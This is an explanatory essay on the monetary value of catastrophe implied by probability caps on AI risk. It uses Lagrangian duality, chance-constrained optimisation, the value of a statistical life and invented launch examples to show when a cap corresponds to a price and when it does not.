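# Shadow prices of catastrophe implied by probability caps on AI risk

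## Probability caps, expected value and shadow prices

A probability cap is a rule that forbids any option whose probability of a stated catastrophe exceeds a fixed number, written ε. Some proposals for governing advanced AI now include such caps. For example, a developer may proceed only if the chance of disaster is at most one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand. The rule doesn't include a sum of money, but when it changes what a developer does, somebody gives up a benefit in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe, and we can calculate a price from those two quantities.

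Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch an AI system that would bring the world $2 trillion of benefits and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe (the numbers are invented). Under a cap of 1 in 10,000, the company may not launch, because the risk is ten times the cap. The benefits don't affect the decision, so the answer would be the same if they were $2 million or $200 trillion.

An expected-value rule multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the loss it would cause, subtracts the result from the benefit, and picks the option with the highest total. To use this rule, the company has to value the catastrophe in the same units as the benefits, which the cap doesn't require. Suppose it values the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. At a probability of one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 billion. Subtracting that from the $2 trillion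 benefit leaves a net gain of $1.9 trillion, so the company launches. It would hold back only if it valued the loss at more than $2,000 trillion.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits of this sort for "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They would weigh the benefits earlier, when the threshold is set. They think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for a threshold to settle a decision alone, so they would treat it as one consideration among several. A probability cap, as used here, is stricter because it rules out any action whose probability of catastrophe exceeds ε.

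### What a constraint costs

The company could also postpone the launch for more safety work, which would cut the benefits to $1.6 trillion and the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 20,000. With the loss at $100 trillion, the expected-value rule still favours launching at once ($1.9 trillion net, against a little under $1.6 trillion). The cap of 1 in 10,000 permits only the postponed launch. This cap is binding because it rules out the option the company would otherwise choose. A cap of 1 in 100 would be slack because both options satisfy it, so the company would still launch at once.

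Whether a cap binds depends on the decision-maker as well as on ε. Someone who put the loss at $1,000 trillion would value the immediate launch at $1 trillion net and the postponed one at $1.55 trillion. They would wait even without the cap of 1 in 10,000, so the cap is slack for them.

Economists measure the burden of a binding constraint by its shadow price, the extra benefit gained per unit by which the constraint is loosened. If a shopkeeper has a fixed weekly budget for stock, and another $100 of stock would sell for $130, then raising the budget by $100 adds $30 of profit. The shadow price of the budget is therefore 30 cents per dollar. If the budget already covers all the stock worth buying, with money left over, another $100 adds nothing and the shadow price is zero. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* describe the shadow price as what a firm would pay for one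 more unit of a scarce raw material. The tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives the example of a firm that must by law use two inputs in equal amounts, and an inspector who offers to overlook a small breach for a bribe. The largest bribe worth paying is the size of the breach times the shadow price, which is given by the Lagrange multiplier, λ.

Under a probability cap, the scarce resource is permitted risk. Suppose raising the cap ε by one in a million would let a developer secure another $300 million of benefits. The shadow price is then $300 million divided by one millionth, or $300 trillion per unit of probability. One unit of probability means a certain catastrophe, so the price is $300 trillion per catastrophe.

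### Constraints on probability

Probability caps are older than worries about AI. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, proposed maximising expected income subject to a limit on the chance that income would be very low. The general method took its name from Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). It grew out of the problem of how much heating oil to make and store when demand depends on the weather, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds had treated in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958).

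The client was Standard Oil of New Jersey. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), the first model was a game against nature, with the weather as a malevolent opponent that could foresee the company's plans. That seemed wrong for weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but demand in some conceivable winters would exceed what it could supply, and on several occasions it already had. So the modellers required the policy to hold almost always, and looked for the plan with the best expected result that met this requirement.

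A cap on AI risk has the same form. The developer chooses the option x with the greatest benefit, subject to

P(catastrophe given x) ≤ ε.

A cap of 1 in 10,000 thus requires a probability of at least 0.9999 that the catastrophe does not happen. Charnes and colleagues also distinguished individual constraints, each limiting one kind of failure, from a joint constraint on all of them together. The distinction applies to AI too, since ten developers who each keep to a 1 percent cap may together run a risk of nearly 10 percent. In the heating-oil case, extraordinary measures from outside the company relieved the shortages, but after human extinction no one would be left to help.

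Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, noted that an investor with a fixed cap on the chance of ruin will refuse to go even slightly above it, however large the gain in expected wealth. No utility function (a numerical scale of value whose average a person tries to maximise) can represent such preferences. A price can still reproduce the particular choice that a cap produces, under conditions that emerge in the derivation.

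### Which catastrophe

The shadow price applies to whichever event the cap covers, and writers on AI risk have very different events in mind. Human extinction is the narrowest, and mass death is broader. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind a 2022 forecasting tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13 percent for mass death from AI. On those figures, a cap of 1 percent for the century would be met if it covered extinction but exceeded if it covered mass death.

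Humans could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and adds that even irrecoverable cases will not always end in extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that definitions vary in how much harm they require and in whether control can be regained. Its own strictest category covers maximally severe and permanent events such as extinction. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, counts any irreversible loss of human control as the catastrophe.

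Some sources combine extinction with other outcomes in a single probability. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of them put the chance above 10 percent. Their answers don't show how much of that probability is for extinction, so a cap that used the survey's wording would imply a shadow price for the two outcomes combined.

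Immediate severity can also differ from damage to the long-term future, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe, and it might permanently lose its agency through gradual institutional change without one. In the paper's accounting identity, the probability of permanent loss equals the probability of the catastrophe times the chance that it proves permanent, plus the probability of permanent loss by some other route. Suppose the catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening and a 10 percent chance of proving permanent, while permanent loss by another route has a 1 percent chance. The total is 0.2 percent plus 1 percent, or 1.2 percent, and a cap on the catastrophe alone would leave most of that unchanged.

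Which event to cap is partly a question of values. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that extinction is a useful concept but finds that it misses some cases that matter. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concedes that permanent disempowerment may not always be an existential catastrophe, since someone who expected AI systems to create a good future would think the loss much smaller. A shadow price that seems modest for extinction might therefore seem absurdly high for a loss of control that left everyone alive and well.

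### The value of a statistical life

Where a catastrophe means deaths, the usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. It is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. EPA (2024) recommends a central figure of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, based on 26 estimates ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, most of them from studies of the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation (DOT)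 uses $14.2 million for 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the idea to AI. According to Gilson (2026), he reasons that if a life is valued at $10 million, society should pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of one death. The shadow price of a cap is calculated the same way, by dividing a sum of money by a change in probability. However, EPA warns that VSL figures come from small changes in risk, and that applying figures for ordinary risks to catastrophic ones may introduce bias.

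### Per launch, per month, per year

A 1 percent cap means little unless we know what period or activity it covers. Other industries specify this. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, and a British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year for the risk of death to a member of the public. Some AI proposals set a limit per month, which lets the total permitted risk grow quickly.

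The tool for adding them up is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Summing the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H). In an example from Gan, the hazard stays at 0.01 a month. Over twelve months H is 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe during the year is about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because the later months add risk only if the earlier ones have passed safely. At the same hazard, the chance is about 45 percent over five years and about 70 percent over ten. To hold the risk to 1 percent a year, a regulator would have to keep the monthly hazard near 0.0008, about a twelfth of what a 1 percent monthly cap allows.

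The forgone benefits and the reduction in probability must cover the same period. Suppose that obeying a cap lowers the hazard from 0.002 to 0.001 a month and costs $100 billion of benefits a month. Dividing the forgone benefits by the reduction in risk gives a shadow price of $100 trillion per catastrophe. Annual figures, with $1.2 trillion of forgone benefits and a drop in probability of about 1.18 percentage points, give almost the same answer, $102 trillion. Mistakenly dividing a year's benefits by a month's reduction in risk would give $1,200 trillion. If a cap postpones a launch by a year, the forgone benefits are only those lost through the delay, which may be worth much less than the technology itself.

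Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan distinguishes danger that accrues for as long as a powerful model is in use from danger that comes with each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. A developer who takes the steps at half the speed halves the monthly danger from stepping, and may come under a monthly cap as a result. But the total danger from the steps stays the same, and the danger from use has more months to build up. Slowing down makes catastrophe less likely overall only if something else changes, for instance if the extra months go into safety research that works. A shadow price based on the monthly figures alone could therefore reflect a reduction in total risk that the cap didn't produce.

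### The question

In the invented example of a company with two possible launches, the cap makes the company postpone, which costs $0.4 trillion in benefits and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.00095. Someone who weighed costs and benefits without a cap would also postpone if they valued the loss from catastrophe at more than about $421 trillion. The question for any cap on AI risk is what valuation of catastrophe would lead such a person to the same choice as the cap, and whether that valuation is believable. Whether $421 trillion is believable depends on the catastrophe. If everyone would die, it is a little over $50,000 per death, far below the figures US agencies use for the value of a statistical life (VSL). If a tenth of humanity would die, it is about half a million dollars per death. If people would lose control of AI but survive, the VSL can't be used to judge the valuation.

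## How a binding cap turns into a price on catastrophe

The company in the invented example had only two launches to choose between. Suppose instead that a developer can adjust a system's power, its safeguards and the length of its testing in small steps, so that accepting a little more risk always brings a little more benefit. Let x be one of the resulting options, with benefit B(x) and probability of catastrophe p(x). The trade-off curve, V(ε), is the greatest benefit the developer can get from an option whose probability of catastrophe is at most ε.

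For an example to work with, let the curve be

V(ε) = $1,000 trillion × √ε.

In this invented example, the benefits equal $1,000 trillion times the square root of the risk of catastrophe. A risk of 1 percent yields $100 trillion of benefits, a risk of 1 in 10,000 yields $10 trillion, and a risk of 1 in a million yields $1 trillion. Returns diminish, so the developer has to accept a hundred times the risk to get ten times the benefit.

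### Moving the cap into the objective

Under a cap of ε, the developer's problem is to

maximise B(x) subject to p(x) ≤ ε.

Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a charge. Choose a number λ, zero or greater, and maximise the following expression over all the options, including those the cap forbids:

B(x) − λ(p(x) − ε).

This is the Lagrangian, and it works like a market in permits. The developer starts with an allowance of ε and can buy or sell permitted risk at λ per unit. An option that uses more than the allowance costs extra, and an option that uses less earns a refund. Multiplying out the bracket gives

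B(x) − λp(x) + λε.

The last term is the value of the whole allowance. With a cap of 1 percent and a price of $5 quadrillion ($5,000 trillion), it comes to $50 trillion. But it adds the same $50 trillion to every option, so it can't affect which one comes out on top. Without it, the options rank by

B(x) − λp(x).

This is an expected-value rule in which the loss from catastrophe is λ. Someone who valued a catastrophe at λ would rank the options in the same order without any cap. The same holds if B(x) is measured in life-years instead of dollars, in which case λ is measured in life-years per catastrophe.

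So far, λ could be any number. The cap has an implied price only if, for some value of λ, the option chosen under the cap ranks first.

### From a price to a cap

It is easiest to start with the price and look for a cap to match. Suppose that x* maximises B(x) − λp(x), and set the cap at the risk that x* itself carries, so that ε = p(x*). Then for every option x that the cap allows:

B(x*) − B(x) ≥ λ(p(x*) − p(x)), because x* has the highest score;

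λ(p(x*) − p(x)) ≥ 0, because x is no riskier than x*.

Hence B(x*) ≥ B(x), and no permitted option has a greater benefit than x*.

Hugh Everett published this result in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). The proof uses no calculus and assumes nothing about the shape of B or p, so it holds whether the options form a smooth range or a list of three. Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not solve every problem, but any solution it finds is correct.

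The lecture notes *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* call this the Lagrangian Sufficiency Theorem and compare adjusting λ to turning a knob until the constraint holds. In *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) describe the search that Everett's paper implies, in which one guesses a price, finds the best option at that price, compares its use of the scarce resource with the limit, and guesses again.

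On the square-root curve, the setting that matches a 1 percent cap is $5 quadrillion. At that price, an option on the curve with risk p has a score, in trillions of dollars, of 1,000√p − 5,000p. Completing the square gives

1,000√p − 5,000p = 50 − 5,000(√p − 0.1)².

The squared term is never negative, so the score can't exceed $50 trillion, and it reaches that maximum only when √p is 0.1, a risk of exactly 1 percent. At that risk, the developer's benefits are $100 trillion and the expected loss is $50 trillion. Halving the risk would lower the score to $45.7 trillion, and doubling it would lower the score to $41.4 trillion. A developer who counted catastrophe as a $5 quadrillion loss would therefore choose a risk of 1 percent even without a cap.

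### From a cap to a price

A regulator sets the cap first, and deriving the price from it requires two assumptions. The trade-off curve must be concave, meaning that each extra unit of risk adds no more benefit than the one before it. At least one option must also have a risk strictly below the cap.

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with the probability of catastrophe on the horizontal axis and the benefit on the vertical axis. Each option is a point, and the trade-off curve runs along the top of the points. Options with equal scores on B(x) − λp(x) lie on a straight line of slope λ, and a higher line means a higher score. The expected-value rule therefore picks the option on the highest of these lines.

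The rule leads to the same choice as the cap only if there is a supporting line at ε, meaning a line that touches the curve there and never passes below it elsewhere. If the curve is concave, the region beneath it has no dents, and every point on the curve has a supporting line. When the choices are all-or-nothing, the curve can have a dent, and there may be no supporting line at ε and therefore no price that leads to the same choice as the cap.

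A supporting line of slope λ means that, for every level of risk q,

V(q) ≤ V(ε) + λ(q − ε).

Now let x* be the option the cap picks, so that B(x*) = V(ε). Any other option x has a benefit of at most V(p(x)). Putting p(x) in place of q gives

B(x) − λp(x) ≤ B(x*) − λε ≤ B(x*) − λp(x*).

The last step holds because x* obeys the cap. So x* has the highest score of all the options, including those the cap forbids.

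The line also can't be vertical, since a vertical line has no finite slope. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows that this is ruled out if at least one option has a risk strictly below the cap, which is called Slater's condition. A cap of zero fails the condition because no option has a risk below zero, and the square-root curve is vertical at zero. At a price of Λ quadrillion dollars, the developer on this curve accepts a risk of 1/(2Λ)², which is above zero however large Λ is. Even at $500,000 quadrillion, the developer would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk. So on this curve, no finite price on catastrophe corresponds to a cap of zero.

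Whether a real trade-off curve is concave depends on the options. According to Brooks and Geoffrion, the basic conditions are that any blend of two available options is also available, that benefits have diminishing returns, and that use of the limited resource grows at a steady or increasing rate. A developer who can add safety testing a week at a time may come close to meeting these conditions, but one who must either release a model or scrap it does not, because no blend of those two options is available.

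### The price as a slope

On a smooth curve, λ is the slope of the curve at the cap. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this from the supporting line. When q is slightly above ε, the inequality for V(q) rearranges to

(V(q) − V(ε)) / (q − ε) ≤ λ.

When q is slightly below ε, the same ratio is at least λ. As q approaches ε from either side, the ratio approaches the slope of the curve at ε, so that slope must equal λ. The price λ is therefore the shadow price of the cap.

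The slope of the square-root curve is $500 trillion divided by √ε, which at a 1 percent cap (√ε = 0.1) is $5 quadrillion per unit of probability. Small changes to the cap give nearly the same figure. Raising it from 1 percent to 1.01 percent adds $0.499 trillion of benefits, or $4.99 quadrillion per unit. Lowering it to 0.99 percent costs $0.501 trillion, or $5.01 quadrillion per unit.

| Cap | Greatest benefit | Implied price of catastrophe | Implied price if all benefits double |
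|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100 trillion | $5 quadrillion | $10 quadrillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $50 quadrillion | $100 quadrillion |
| 1 in a million | $1 trillion | $500 quadrillion | $1,000 quadrillion |

Making the cap a hundred times stricter raises the shadow price of catastrophe tenfold, because the curve is steeper at lower risks. The developer under the strictest cap is turning down risks that would each bring a large benefit.

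The price also depends on the size of the benefits. If every option's benefit doubles, the best option under the cap stays the same, because the cap allows the same options and their ranking by benefit hasn't changed. But the price that reproduces this choice must double too, because 2B(x) − 2λp(x) ranks the options in the same order as B(x) − λp(x). Someone who still valued catastrophe at $5 quadrillion would respond to the doubled benefits by accepting a 4 percent risk, and only someone who valued it at $10 quadrillion would stay at 1 percent. A cap therefore implies no price on its own, and the same 1 percent cap can imply a modest or an enormous valuation of catastrophe, depending on the benefits.

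The slope is a poor guide to large changes in a cap. Because the supporting line lies above the curve, the slope overstates what a developer would gain from a much looser cap and understates what a much stricter one would cost. At the $5 quadrillion price, loosening the cap from 1 percent to 4 percent would add $150 trillion, but on the actual curve it adds $100 trillion. Tightening the cap from 1 percent to 1 in 10,000 would cost $49.5 trillion at that price, but on the actual curve it costs $90 trillion.

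Nobody knows the whole trade-off curve for advanced AI, but a few points on it are enough to bound the price. Suppose an analyst knows only three options on the square-root curve, with risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent and benefits of $70.7 trillion, $100 trillion and $141.4 trillion, and the cap is 1 percent. Moving to 2 percent would add $41.4 trillion for one more percentage point of risk, so anyone who stays at 1 percent must value catastrophe at $4.14 quadrillion or more. Moving to 0.5 percent would give up $29.3 trillion to remove half a percentage point, so they must also value it at $5.86 quadrillion or less. The price from the full curve, $5 quadrillion, lies between these bounds.

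The same method gives a much wider range for the company with two launches. Comparing the postponed launch with the immediate one gave the lower bound of $421 trillion. If the company could also abandon the system, with no benefit and no risk, the upper bound would be $32 quadrillion, the postponed launch's $1.6 trillion benefit divided by its risk of 1 in 20,000. Any valuation of catastrophe between these bounds would lead to the same choice as the cap.

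### Losses already counted

The developer on the square-root curve has so far counted only benefits. Most people would also count some loss from catastrophe before anyone imposed a cap. Call that loss L. The developer then maximises B(x) − Lp(x) subject to the cap, and the Lagrangian, without its constant, becomes

B(x) − Lp(x) − λp(x) = B(x) − (L + λ)p(x).

The implied price of catastrophe is now L + λ, where L is the loss already counted and λ is the amount the cap adds.

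Suppose L is $2 quadrillion. Without a cap, the developer would choose a risk of 6.25 percent, so a cap of 1 percent binds. At 1 percent, the marginal benefit of risk is $5 quadrillion per unit of probability, and the marginal expected loss is $2 quadrillion. The surcharge is the difference, $3 quadrillion, and the implied price is still $5 quadrillion. If L were $100 trillion, the surcharge would be $4.9 quadrillion and the implied price would again be $5 quadrillion.

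If L were $10 quadrillion, the developer would choose a risk of 0.25 percent even without a cap. The 1 percent cap would then be slack, and loosening it would add nothing because the developer isn't using all the risk already allowed. The surcharge is therefore zero, and the developer chooses using its own price of $10 quadrillion. More generally, when there is a supporting line, either the chosen option uses the whole allowance or λ is zero. Everett's original condition required the chosen option to meet every limit exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion relaxed it so that an option could use less than a limit allowed if that limit's multiplier was zero.

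To find the implied price of a cap, an analyst therefore has to check what the forgone benefits already include. If they are net of the expected harm from catastrophe, the slope gives only the surcharge. With L at $2 quadrillion, the analyst would report $3 quadrillion instead of $5 quadrillion. A smaller correction applies if the benefits arrive only when no catastrophe happens. B(x) is then an average over both outcomes, so it already reflects the loss of the benefits that a catastrophe would destroy. Those benefits are worth about $100 trillion at the 1 percent cap, and adding them would raise the implied price by 2 percent.

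### Solving capped problems by pricing failure

Engineers who design robots and spacecraft use this equivalence in their calculations. *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, studied a concept for a 2018 Mars rover. It treated the landing and the drive as four successive decisions and looked for the plan with the least driving that kept the probability of mission failure below a chosen bound. The usual tool for such problems is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the mission to find the best action at each step. It needs costs that add up from step to step. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, points out that a limit on the chance of failing at any time during the mission doesn't have that additive form.

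Tech Briefs, a magazine about new engineering work, explained in an article on the NASA research that an arbitrary penalty for failure gives no explicit bound on the probability of failure. Designers can instead choose the penalty by Lagrange's method. They define a quantity that equals 1 if the mission fails and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is the probability of failure, so a penalty of λ for each failure adds λ times that probability to the expected cost. This term replaces the cap as a separate constraint, and the designers adjust λ until the probability of failure meets the cap.

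*Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) computes the price of failure for a simulated robot that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle or the outer wall. The algorithm first tries a price of zero. If the best policy at that price is already safe enough, the cap is slack and the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm starts from a positive price, calculates the failure probability of the best policy at that price, and raises or lowers the price in proportion to the gap between that probability and the cap.

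At a price of 0.05, the best controls pushed the robot towards the obstacle or the wall from most starting points, because crashing carried a small penalty and ended the running costs. At 0.13, they steered it hard away from the edges. As the permitted risk rose, the matching price fell, as it does on the square-root curve.

Patil and colleagues also proved that the duality gap, the difference between the best result under the cap and the result calculated by putting a price on failure, is zero in their setting. The proof requires that the random disturbances act on the robot through the same channels as its controls, that some policy is strictly safer than the cap, and that the failure probability changes continuously with the price. The researchers assumed the last requirement and conjectured that it holds under mild conditions.

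Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, simulated a vehicle that had to stay out of a restricted area for its whole journey with 90 percent probability. They found the price of a failure, 12,645, by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. The average running cost of a journey was 7,260, so the requirement priced one failure at about 1.7 times the cost of an average journey. They also showed that the trade-off curve has the shape the converse requires if the designer may choose randomly between two policies before the start.

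Schmid and colleagues' method charges the vehicle once, when it first enters the restricted area. Staying there adds no further charge, so the vehicle carries on through the area by the lowest-cost route. The earlier method of Ono and colleagues charged for every step spent there, so the vehicle left quickly, but the average cost at the same level of safety was higher, at 7,580. In a fishery model that sought the largest catch while keeping a 75 percent chance that the stock never collapsed, the one-time charge led the fleet to take whatever fish were left once a collapse looked likely. Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies may be "controversial" in many applications.

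The price implied by an AI cap is also the same for every catastrophe, however severe. Making a catastrophe smaller or easier to recover from doesn't help a developer meet the cap unless the event no longer meets the definition of catastrophe.

A charge can instead depend on how badly things go wrong. Branda (2012), in *Chance Constrained Problems*, analysed penalties proportional to the size of a violation. For any cap, a large enough penalty leads to a choice that satisfies it. But the penalised and capped problems become equivalent only in the limit, as the penalty grows and the permitted probability shrinks towards zero. The charge has to apply to the event itself to reproduce a cap on its probability exactly.

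The price also depends on the situation in which the cap applies. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends the method to systems that run indefinitely. A single limit on the whole future has a single price, however many decisions it covers, but that price generally varies with the system's starting state. With a separate limit for each moment, the price would also vary with the current state. An AI cap that applied afresh each month could therefore have a different price each month.

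Better safety methods could raise the price of catastrophe implied by an unchanged cap. Suppose new research cut the risk of every option on the square-root curve to a quarter of what it was. A developer under the 1 percent cap could now choose an option that used to carry a 4 percent risk, and the greatest benefit available would double from $100 trillion to $200 trillion. The slope of the curve at the cap would also double, so the cap would imply a price of $10 quadrillion instead of $5 quadrillion.

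## All-or-nothing choices and the limits of the equivalence

A smooth trade-off curve gives one price of catastrophe at each cap. But many decisions about AI are all-or-nothing. A company launches a system or shelves it, and a regulator grants a licence or refuses it. Such decisions often give only an upper or a lower bound on the price, and no price would lead to some of the choices made under a cap.

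### What a yes or a no implies

Take a project with benefit B and probability of catastrophe p, and suppose the alternative is to do nothing, with no benefit and no risk. An expected-value rule that prices catastrophe at λ gives the project a score of B − λp and gives doing nothing a score of zero. Therefore:

refusing the project implies λ ≥ B/p;

accepting the project implies λ ≤ B/p.

The project breaks even when catastrophe is priced at B/p, which is $750 trillion for a project worth $3 trillion with a 0.4 percent risk. Someone who turns that project down must price catastrophe at $750 trillion or more, but the refusal sets no upper limit. Someone who accepts it could hold any price from zero to $750 trillion.

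The bounds change if doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose a risk of r remains without the project, perhaps because rivals carry on while one company holds back. Refusing the project then lowers the risk by only p − r, and the break-even price becomes B/(p − r). If r is 0.3 percent in the same example, refusing implies a price of at least $3,000 trillion. If r is greater than p, no price can justify refusing, since the project would both bring a benefit and lower the risk.

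### A choice that no price explains

Suppose a developer under a 1 percent cap has three options (the numbers are again invented). It can keep its existing system, worth $10 trillion with no risk; give a new system a limited release, worth $12 trillion with a 1 percent risk; or give the new system a full release, worth $20 trillion with a 2 percent risk. The cap rules out the full release, so the developer chooses the limited release, which is worth $2 trillion more than the existing system.

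For an expected-value rule to favour the limited release over the existing system, the extra $2 trillion must be worth one percentage point of risk, so the price of catastrophe can be at most $200 trillion. For the rule to favour the limited release over the full one, a further $8 trillion must not be worth another percentage point, so the price must be at least $800 trillion. No price meets both conditions, as the scores at three different prices show:

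| Price of catastrophe | Existing system | Limited release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $16 trillion |
| $500 trillion | $10 trillion | $7 trillion | $10 trillion |
| $800 trillion | $10 trillion | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |

The full release is the best choice if the price of catastrophe is below $500 trillion, and the existing system is best if it is above. On a graph of benefit against risk, the limited release lies $3 trillion below the straight line joining the other two options. It would have a supporting line, and therefore a price at which it could be chosen, only if it were worth at least $15 trillion.

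An analyst who compared the limited release only with the full release would report that the cap implies a price of $800 trillion or more for catastrophe. But someone who put that price on catastrophe would keep the existing system. A price calculated from the forgone benefits can therefore be wrong if the analyst doesn't also check the safer options.

The $3 trillion shortfall is also the duality gap between the capped result and the priced one. Under the permit scheme behind Lagrange's method, an option within the cap incurs no charge and may earn a refund, so it never scores less than its benefit. The highest score at any price is therefore an upper bound on the best benefit the cap allows. At a price of $500 trillion, this bound reaches its lowest value, $15 trillion, which is $3 trillion more than the $12 trillion the cap allows.

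*A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), a letter in reply to Everett, disputed the description of the multiplier method as "fail-safe". It considered simple problems in which only the benefit function has the wrong shape. The best option at each price is easy to find in these problems, but there seems to be no way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation of the solution. With the developer's three options, a search over prices finds the existing system and the full release but never the limited release. Brooks and Geoffrion were more hopeful about problems with a great many options. If the options lie close together along the upper edge of the graph, the search will probably find one close to the best permitted choice.

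Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar warning about controllers that learn by trial and error. Outside special cases such as convex problems, nothing guarantees that a fixed penalty for failure will reproduce the capped solution. They also proved a limit on the size of the gap. For a controller that must stay in a safe region from time 0 to time T, and that can represent any policy based on its current state, the gap is at most

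λ̂ × δ × T/(T + 1).

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure. The multiplier λ̂ is the shadow price in a stricter version of the problem, which limits the average share of time spent outside the safe region. Tightening the cap lowers δ but can also raise λ̂, because the stricter problem's constraint becomes harder to satisfy, so a strict cap doesn't guarantee a small gap.

### Filling the gap with a lottery

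The developer could also toss a coin, keeping the existing system on heads and making the full release on tails. The expected benefit would be $15 trillion and the overall probability of catastrophe 1 percent. The coin toss thus carries the same risk as the limited release, but its expected benefit is $3 trillion higher.

If the developer may use lotteries with any odds, the trade-off curve becomes a straight line from the existing system to the full release. Its slope is $500 trillion per unit of probability, so the cap has a price again and the duality gap is zero. At that price the two options are equally good, and so is every lottery between them. The developer therefore needs the cap as well as the price to determine the odds, which are one half.

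*Dynamic Programming and Probabilistic Constraints* (White 1974) describes this remedy for sequential decisions, including those with limits on the probability that a system enters certain states. White found that multiplier methods readily produce optimal policies, but that these policies may leave gaps in the constraint levels they reach. In the three-option example, prices produce only risks of 0 and 2 percent, so every cap between them falls in a gap. White showed that mixed policies, which choose between options by lottery with fixed probabilities, fill such gaps. In some general circumstances, an analyst can calculate ordinary policies first and build the best mixtures from them.

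Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, calculated such a mixture for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target region with a probability of 60 percent. At the right price, two policies tied. One had an average cost of 10.45 and reached the target 51.72 percent of the time, while the other had an average cost of 13.57 and succeeded 64.04 percent of the time. To reach 60 percent overall, the controller must choose the more reliable policy with probability

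(60 − 51.72) / (64.04 − 51.72) ≈ 0.67.

The average cost is then 12.55. Dividing the difference in cost by the difference in reliability gives a price of about 25 per failure. The controller draws a policy at random once, before the vehicle sets off, and keeps to it until the end. With a single cap, a mixture never needs more than two policies, because any point on a straight edge of the trade-off curve lies between two others.

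In some problems the gap is zero even without a lottery. Patil and colleagues prove this for continuous-time control without assuming that the problem is concave. Their proof relies on the failure probability changing smoothly with the price. Each price gives an upper estimate of the best result possible under the cap. If the best policy at the price where this estimate is lowest had a risk above the cap, a slightly higher price would give a lower estimate, and if its risk were below the cap, a slightly lower price would. Its risk must therefore equal the cap, and no permitted policy does better.

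This reasoning fails for the developer with three options because the chosen risk jumps from 2 percent to zero as the price passes $500 trillion, where the two options tie. Patil and colleagues avoid such ties by requiring the penalty on control to match the noise, so that steering is penalized less in directions with more random disturbance. Each price then has a single best policy. They concede that their condition on how disturbances enter the system is restrictive when some of the randomness comes from uncertainty about the model itself. Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is uncertainty about the model.

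### Whether anyone could adopt the lottery

Someone who cared only about the expected benefit and the total probability of catastrophe would prefer the coin toss to the limited release. Brooks and Geoffrion took a similar view of optimisation problems in general, writing that a problem should have included mixed strategies from the start if they have a "legitimate and acceptable interpretation". A government would probably struggle to defend tossing a coin to decide whether to take a 2 percent risk of human extinction on those grounds.

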